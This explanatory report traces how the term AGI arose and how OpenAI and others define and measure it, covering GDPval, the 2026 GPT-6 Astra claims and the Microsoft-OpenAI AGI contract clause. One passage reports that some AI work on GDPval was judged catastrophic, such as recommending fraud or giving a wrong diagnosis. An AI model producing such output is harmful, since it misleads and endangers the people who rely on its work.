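# How frontier AI developers define and operationalise artificial general intelligence

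## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what would make it measurable?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad abilities at or above some human level. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition, a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all said they intend to build it. Definitions differ on which abilities count and which people set the level, and public claims about AGI often specify neither. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out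 that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and fully automated armies would make a stand-off between equal powers unstable, and used the term for the software that could run them. Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace humans in such work.

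AI researchers got the term from a separate source. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so". The editors had reason to avoid the existing phrase "strong AI", which implied that everyone else's work was "weak" and which philosophers already used for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

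*Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented the term as a name for a body of work that had none. It described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems, including problems unknown to them when they were built. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one contains no comparison with people. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the label as an attempt to return to the field's original goal, after projects such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had pulled effort toward single tasks. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the label as an insult to everybody else's research.

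Legg then tried to define intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, worked through definitions from psychology and AI and reduced them to one line: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, say a game or a workplace, and it pays out a numerical reward for success. They turned the sentence into a formula:

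$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The left side is the intelligence score of an agent π. The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Failing in a simple environment therefore lowers an agent's score more than failing in a complicated one.

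Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns a high reward in chess, a single fairly complicated environment, and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards before, picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This ranking reflects the generality that the AGI researchers were after.

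Nobody can run the test, though, because K is not computable. No general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. Legg and Hutter offered the formula as a definition and left a workable test to later research. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) repeats that the formula cannot evaluate real agents directly and proposes a substitute. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale, because an IQ score only places a person within a group, so their formula does not mark the human level. Better approximations would not change this, and a claim to have built AGI, in the sense companies now use, depends on knowing where that level is.

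### Breadth, depth and superintelligence

A single score also mixes generality, meaning how many kinds of task a system can do, with performance, meaning how well it does each. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learned to continue a text, were barely articulate, yet a user could ask them for almost anything. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework grades systems on both generality and performance.

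Much of the disagreement over whether AGI already exists comes from weighing breadth and depth differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which is a claim about breadth. Earlier in 2026, Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that we did not, because the systems of the time still did worse than almost everyone at some tasks, such as managing anything that took more than a couple of days. That is a claim about depth, specifically in the systems' weakest abilities. Both claims could be true of the same systems.

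Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing, natural or artificial, because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Goertzel partly agrees, writing that no real intelligence will ever be totally general. If Gopnik is right, there is no reason to expect a single underlying quantity for a test to measure. Researchers could still count how many tasks on a stated list a system does as well as people, and most practical definitions of AGI require only that.

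Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability, which places it further along the performance scale than AGI. METR describes it as more capable at intellectual tasks than every skilled human. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose definitions Todd reproduces, defines it as a system that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, outperforms the best humans by twice as much as they outperform the median professional. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

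The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so "super intelligence" can mean any AI in US federal documents from this period. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI" in December.

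### Models, training and tests

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more probable. Repeating this step an enormous number of times produces a language model. Developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes.

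Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. A program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits, so text compression results illustrate the scale. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, while people, who can also use logic and knowledge of the world, needed about 1 bit. Perplexity expresses loss as a number of equally likely options. A loss of 1 bit per character is equivalent to choosing between 2 characters each time, and 1.5 bits to choosing among about 2.8. Developers use fitted formulas called scaling laws to relate loss to a model's size, data and training compute. Loss does not directly measure ability, and Legg and Hutter also noted the objection that a powerful compressor might not translate easily into a general-purpose AI.

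Most tests of ability are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They usually test a model together with its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can run code or carry notes from one step to the next. A bare model can only produce output in response to input. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts and a bare model's score would not show how the product performs. They admit that a model then seems to become more intelligent whenever somebody improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

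### What an operational definition has to fix

An operational definition specifies how to measure and judge whether a term applies. For AGI, it has to specify the tasks, the human baseline, the threshold, the conditions and the judge.

The tasks used to define AGI have changed over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Mitchell told Scientific American that, as robots kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A task list can also be too easy to prepare for. Legg and Hutter imagined a machine made of separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, which would earn a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. An IQ score is informative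 about a person only because someone who earns it would also be good at other things.

A definition that uses "human level" needs to specify which humans. Todd argues that beating randomly selected people is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs. METR sets its working definition at expert level and includes complex projects that last months. Either choice is defensible, but somebody has to measure the chosen group on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools as the AI, or the baseline is a guess about what people can do.

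A threshold sets how well the system must perform relative to the baseline, and on how many of the listed abilities. If scores are averaged, strong arithmetic can hide a poor memory, but if every ability must reach the baseline, one weakness disqualifies the system. Burnell and colleagues warn that a model's results can vary widely when it attempts the same task several times, so a definition should also state whether one success in five tries counts.

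The conditions to state are cost, tools and autonomy. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that tools matter for humans too, since a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and mathematical software raises the level again. Cost is more disputed. Legg and Hutter hold that it has no place in a definition of intelligence, since nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. That seems right about intelligence, but cost does matter to claims about replacing workers, because a system that does a bookkeeper's job for a thousand times the wage will not replace any bookkeepers. Autonomy needs stating because if a person picks the best of ten drafts, some of the performance is the person's.

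The choice of judge can change the result even when people agree on everything else. In the Turing test, judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a human. Legg and Hutter note that the results vary with the judges, who have mistaken plainly unintelligent programs for people and at least one person for a program. A judge explained the second mistake by saying that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The interests of whoever defines AGI matter too. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it, and that the term is a way to avoid accountability. A milder conclusion is that developers should not assess their own systems. Burnell and colleagues, writing from inside a developer, ask for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

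An invented example shows how much the result depends on each item. Suppose a company tests a system on 1,000 office tasks, 20 from each of 50 occupations, and calls it AGI if it completes at least as many as the median practitioners of those occupations. A person may restart the system when it gets stuck, and company staff mark the work. The practitioners complete 700 tasks and the system completes 760, so it passes. Each row below changes one item and keeps the model and the other four items the same.

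| Item changed | New rule | People | System | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Add 200 projects that each last a month | 840 of 1,200 | 790 of 1,200 | Fail |
| Human baseline | Use the top tenth of practitioners | 850 | 760 | Fail |
| Threshold | Match people in every occupation, not just in total | 50 of 50 occupations | 44 of 50 occupations | Fail |
| Conditions | Nobody may restart the system | 700 | 640 | Fail |
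| Judge | Outside practitioners mark the work without knowing who did it | 700 | 680 | Fail |

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed with the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive benchmark of unfamiliar environments whose goals the player has to work out. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that ran the evaluation, and 99.9% in a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a definition required a score of 90% but did not specify the harness, whether Astra met it would depend on which harness was used.

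## What does OpenAI mean by AGI?

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018 on how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) paraphrased this as a wish to make machines smarter than people, which is a different idea. OpenAI's definition is about work, so people can apply it without first settling what intelligence is or whether a machine understands anything. Work also has prices, and governments keep statistics on it. But anyone applying the definition still has to make several choices that OpenAI left open.

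### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

"Economically valuable work" is any work that somebody will pay for. OpenAI did not restrict it to work at a computer, so read literally it includes plumbing, nursing and construction. The definition omits abilities that nobody pays for. Togelius (2025) tried to write the most defensible economic definition of AGI and concluded that even this was much narrower than the popular idea of a machine that can do anything. It excluded physical manipulation, anything people have not worked out how to monetise, and anything that is hard to describe as a task.

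OpenAI did not specify whether "most" means most hours, most wages or a majority of some other total. In a hypothetical economy where office work accounts for 40% of hours and 60% of wages, a system that outperformed people at all office work and nothing else would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. The result also depends on the date used. If AI makes some kind of work very cheap, that work may shrink as a share of the economy's value, so a system could do most of what was valuable in 2018 but less than half of what is valuable when it arrives.

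"Outperform humans" is a higher standard than matching them, but OpenAI did not specify which humans, or whether the system must do better on quality, speed or cost. Togelius's version requires only quality competitive with an average professional. A system that drafts a slightly worse contract than a lawyer, in two minutes and for a dollar, outperforms the lawyer on speed and cost but not on quality.

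"Highly autonomous" presumably rules out a tool that a person has to steer at every step, but it doesn't specify how long a system must work unaided or how much people may check its work. Because "systems" is plural, a collection of specialised programs might satisfy the definition even if none of them is general.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI, but the company never attached a test to the definition. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has more or less conceded the problem. Windows Central quotes him as saying of AGI on the Big Technology Podcast that "we never defined that".

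In its charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The details would be left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that trigger would mean estimating the odds that a project will build AGI, with no agreed way to tell whether a system meets OpenAI's definition.

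### What OpenAI has changed since 2018

*Our vision for the future of AGI*, a statement on OpenAI's website, offers a second definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, Altman used the same words in an essay in February 2023. Unlike the charter definition, this one does not mention work or autonomy. A system that gave brilliant answers but could not carry out a project might meet this definition but not the charter's, while a system that did most jobs well but had no grasp of anything else might meet only the charter's.

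In April 2026, Altman published *Our principles*, which set out five principles to guide the company: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) used the term "AGI" twice and did not define it. The charter, which is shorter, uses it 12 times. Euronews (2026) described the change as a de-emphasis of AGI. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he did not repeat the promise to stop competing and assist a rival.

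Altman did not mention the charter in the new document, so it is unclear whether the principles replace it. In June 2026, OpenAI still had the charter on its website, with the 2018 definition unchanged. That month, OpenAI (2026) again stated its mission in terms of AGI in its public policy agenda and listed the five new principles as its guide. The company has kept the goal and the old definition but now writes less about both.

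### Five levels and an automated researcher

In July 2024 OpenAI shared a scale of progress with its employees, and Bloomberg reported it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, lists five levels:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
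4. Systems that can aid in invention.
5. Systems that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Executives told employees that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Level 2 is the closest to an operational definition because it compares the system with a specific group of people working without tools. But it doesn't specify which problems to test or what score counts as a pass. The other levels describe kinds of activity without stating how well a system must perform them, so a system that takes actions could meet Level 3 even if it does so badly.

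Goldman noticed that none of the levels is labelled AGI. The scale also does not match the charter definition, because a system that could run one kind of organisation might not outperform people at most work. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" in a January 2025 interview and said that each of the five levels would count as AGI for some people. He hoped that the levels would show progress more specifically than a yes-or-no question about AGI.

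OpenAI also had a reason to be wary of precise measurement. Fortune (2025), citing Wired, reports that people inside the company had debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder to declare AGI later. At the time, declaring AGI would have restricted Microsoft's access to OpenAI's future technology.

In October 2025 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a narrower goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal covers a single occupation, which OpenAI employs many people to do and can observe closely. It also matters to the company because OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. If that is right, an automated researcher could arrive well before AI outperforms people at most work, and then speed up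 progress towards that point.

OpenAI was showing something like the intern by August 2026. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TIME cover story about the company, describes an automated research system that could complete a week of a junior AI researcher's work. That is more concrete than anything in the five levels, but it specifies only the length of the work, not how reliably the system completes it. The description would fit a system that finishes such a job only one time in five, which could not replace the junior researcher.

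### GDPval, a test of paid work

OpenAI came closest to measuring "economically valuable work" with a benchmark called GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, classified every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

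Professionals from those occupations then wrote tasks based on their own work. They had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The full set contains 1,320 tasks. They take an expert about seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. The main results come from 220 of these tasks, which OpenAI released publicly.

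Another professional from the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work by people and models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Some disagreement is natural, since graders considered style and appearance as well as correctness, but it means that whether a model is rated "better than an expert" depends somewhat on which expert is judging.

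Claude Opus 4.1, a competitor's model, did best in the first round, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. OpenAI has since reported scores, again counting ties, of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

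GDPval specifies the tasks, the human baseline and the judges with some care, but OpenAI never set a score at which a system would count as AGI. OpenAI did not claim that GPT-5.2 was AGI, although it matched experts on most of the tasks, and Altman still said in August 2026 that the company had not quite got there. GDPval is more lenient than the charter in one respect, because its headline figure includes ties, while the charter requires AI to outperform people.

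The benchmark also covers much less than "most economically valuable work". GDPval includes 44 of the 831 occupations listed in the wage statistics behind it. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded manual labour and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten know-how, confidential personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people, which is a large part of many office jobs.

GDPval also provides the full context at the start and asks for one finished product, whereas real work often begins with finding out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models also won less often on longer tasks.

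A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing work to other experts, who most often rated it usable but weaker than the human version. In 23% of ratings, the new expert preferred the model's version. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for errors like giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. An employer might accept many slightly weaker slide decks but no wrong diagnoses.

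### What checking costs

The GDPval paper also contains a calculation that helps with the words "highly autonomous". Suppose an expert gives a task to a model, checks the result, and does the whole task again by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

The expected time per task is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert spends checking its output, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. In the GDPval subset, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as an expert, but experts who checked its output and redid the unsuccessful tasks were only 1.12 times as fast as they would have been without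 it.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if nobody checks | Speed-up with checking and redoing | Cost saving with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |

A figure below 1 means that using the model wasted time or money. Checking takes about 27% as long as doing the task, so a model has to win a little over 27% of the time before it saves any time. Even if a model were instant and won every time, an expert who spent 109 minutes checking each task would be only about 3.7 times as fast as before. Larger gains depend on people trusting the system enough to stop checking, and GDPval does not measure whether they should.

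These estimates are rough. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the estimates overstate the cost of repeated attempts, since an expert would improve the instructions and get quicker at reviewing. The estimates also leave out the time that companies already spend reviewing human work. On the other hand, they omit the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh all the savings.

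### August and September 2026

OpenAI's executives cited no GDPval score or other agreed threshold when they began to say that AGI was close. Altman had alternated between confidence about AGI and impatience with the term. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune, 2025). By August he was telling CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). In July 2026 he said that AGI was very near and that GPT-5.6, then OpenAI's model, was close to the threshold, according to 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*.

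The year-end forecast comes from *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), the TIME cover story of 26 August 2026. Heath interviewed OpenAI's leaders after Anthropic had overtaken the company in revenue and a security incident had forced it to pause some training. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese analysis published in September, collects the executives' statements from late August. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI. Altman said it was not quite there but by the end of the year would have an internal system he would call AGI. Brockman suggested that people might look back in two years and see this as the period when AGI arrived.

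It is unclear what Chen's figure is a percentage of. If it meant that OpenAI's systems outperformed people at 80% of economically valuable work, the company would already have met its own definition, which requires only "most". It could instead refer to the research or time remaining, or simply express a feeling of being close. As 钛媒体 points out, nobody outside OpenAI can check the denominator. Altman's forecast has a similar weakness, because he would decide whether the system counted as AGI. Since the system would be internal, customers, regulators and competitors would not have to agree. A better test, proposed by 钛媒体, is whether OpenAI can show by the end of 2026 that an internal system clearly outperforms people on a broad, independently sampled set of valuable tasks.

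Altman dismissed the term again shortly afterwards. Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, reports that he complained on a podcast that AGI was badly defined and called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Hermes places the remark two days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, while 钛媒体 presents it as Altman tempering the celebrations afterwards. The earlier timing seems more likely, because Hermes wrote the day after the launch and gives the more specific date. If so, Altman was not correcting Brockman, who had yet to speak.

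OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered "I think it might be about this model", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said that in his personal view OpenAI had reached AGI, but that he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified.

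Brockman was even less specific about which model reached AGI in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he recorded before the launch and Thompson (2026) published the next day. In 卜's Chinese translation, *OpenAI总裁*, Brockman says that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, and that in a sense the AGI era had already begun. This makes AGI a matter of majority opinion and leaves open which of the three models qualifies. In the same interview, he also used "an AGI" in another sense, to mean the single unified product that OpenAI wanted to build.

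Some coverage was firmer than Brockman had been about whether Astra was AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, wrote that Brockman had told reporters Astra qualified, although the same article includes his remark about leaving that to the reader. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed the claim to the company and wrote that Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. The two articles also gave readers different OpenAI definitions by which to judge Astra. Franzen quoted the charter's line about economically valuable work, while Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

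When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", but he did not say yes. Goldman noted that OpenAI's stated policy in 2024 was that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI.

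## What happened when AGI became a term in a contract?

Under its agreements with OpenAI from 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI's main commercial partner, could use and sell OpenAI's technology until OpenAI built AGI, and would then lose some or all of its rights. A dispute about what AGI meant could therefore have become a dispute about who owned some of the most valuable models in the industry. The companies published summaries of some versions of the agreement. The evidence for the other versions comes from exhibits in a 2026 trial and press reports about private documents.

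| Version | Who judged | Test | What AGI would have ended | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence, which did not cover AGI | Company announcement, court documents |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's rights to later technology, though perhaps not before 2030 | Press reports |
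| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not published | Revenue share, exclusivity and access to research methods | Company announcement |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged and not published | Unchanged | Joint statement |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing in the published terms | Company announcement |

### The 2019 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) planned to cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies" instead of building a product, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. The deal did not cover AGI. OpenAI had already warned investors in a 2018 term sheet that nobody could be sure what money would be for once AGI existed (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far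 in Musk v. Altman*, 2026).

Brockman's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract defined it differently, but outsiders learned this only in May 2026, when the contract became a trial exhibit. Its definition, quoted in The Verge's trial coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026), is almost word for word the charter's. The contract refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems", so a collection of specialised programs might satisfy the charter but not the contract. Otherwise the contract has the same gaps as the charter.

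OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when the company had reached AGI, according to the *Complaint* (2024) that began co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The complaint is one side's account, but Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI alone could decide. OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI early, because that would have kept its best system from Microsoft, while Microsoft would have gained from a later declaration. Microsoft's potential losses grew as it built its products on OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted to secure access to the intellectual property from the partnership, GeekWire reported.

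### The $100 billion test

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2023, and the companies signed a new agreement that year but did not publish it. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information described its terms, using documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to that report, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim under its cap on returns, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this condition as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

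The profit test makes more sense as a way to repay investors than as a definition of intelligence. Microsoft had taken a large risk and wanted to keep its rights until the technology could earn back its investment. Willison also quotes a 2023 piece in which the columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and then ending its relationship with them.

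Profit can be measured by agreed accounting rules and checked by auditors, but it depends on prices, costs and competition as well as on what a system can do. Suppose two companies own identical systems that can do almost any office job. If one has no rivals and makes $100 billion, while the other has five rivals with equally good systems, cuts its prices close to cost and makes almost nothing, only the first would meet the profit test. A company could also earn $100 billion from a very good search engine that could do nothing else, which is presumably why the agreement kept the older definition, if The Decoder's account is right.

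The reported wording also made the test less measurable than it looks. It required the *ability* to generate the profit, so someone would have had to forecast what a system could earn. A forecast of $100 billion over many years depends heavily on assumptions about customers and rivals, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have had opposing interests in how optimistic those assumptions were.

The required sum may also have grown. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports a target from Microsoft planning documents disclosed at the trial. According to California Insider, the target would rise with inflation plus 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Four increases of 20% would take $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation. The documents do not prove that this target was part of the AGI test, but it is close to the $100 billion that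 The Information reported for all the early investors. If the target was part of the test, the threshold for AGI would have roughly doubled in four years for reasons unrelated to AI.

A high profit threshold favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The Information described the $100 billion threshold as a total, but Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed it meant annual profit, and so went too far in concluding that the partnership would last "basically forever". A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If so, declaring AGI early would have gained OpenAI less than the clause suggested.

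### The expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, a news analysis, estimates that OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not converted by the end of the year. Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, and it used the negotiations to end OpenAI's sole control of the decision. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published on 28 October, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it.

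AGI would also cost Microsoft less than before. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. It stood to lose the following:

- its share of OpenAI's revenue, which would continue only until the panel verified AGI;
- its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first;
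- its exclusive IP rights, and the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

OpenAI still gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft now held about 27% of OpenAI, so for every dollar that OpenAI no longer had to pay it, Microsoft would recover only about 27 cents as a shareholder. The new terms let Microsoft pursue AGI on its own, but thresholds on computing power would apply to its models if it used OpenAI's IP to do so before a declaration, so in this respect it might have preferred an early one.

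Those computing thresholds show that the companies could write a measurable limit when they wanted one. Engineers can count the operations used in training without agreeing on what intelligence is. The companies published no comparable measure for AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that they did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant.

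A panel of independent experts would have less to gain from the answer than OpenAI or Microsoft, and businesses often send disputes to outside experts for this reason. But an accountant who settles a dispute over a company's profits applies existing accounting rules. Members of the AGI panel would have had to fill the gaps in the definition themselves, unless the private contract did it for them. Without a stated test, the result could have depended on who chose the panel. Labour economists might have asked whether employers could replace most of their staff, while AI researchers might have looked at benchmark scores, and the same model could have passed with one panel and failed with the other.

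The companies' leaders gave the panel little guidance on what counts as AGI. In a joint podcast about the deal, Altman and Nadella had no shared definition or timeline for AGI, according to The Decoder. Fortune's account of the deal used OpenAI's earlier public definition, but described AGI as performing most valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as or better than a human. That version is considerably easier to meet than the charter's because it leaves out manual work and only requires AGI to match human performance.

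On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own deal still held. The companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether it was the 2019 sentence, the $100 billion test, some combination of the two or something new.

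### The end of the clause

Two months later, the companies dropped the clause from their published terms. The agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April does not mention AGI. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

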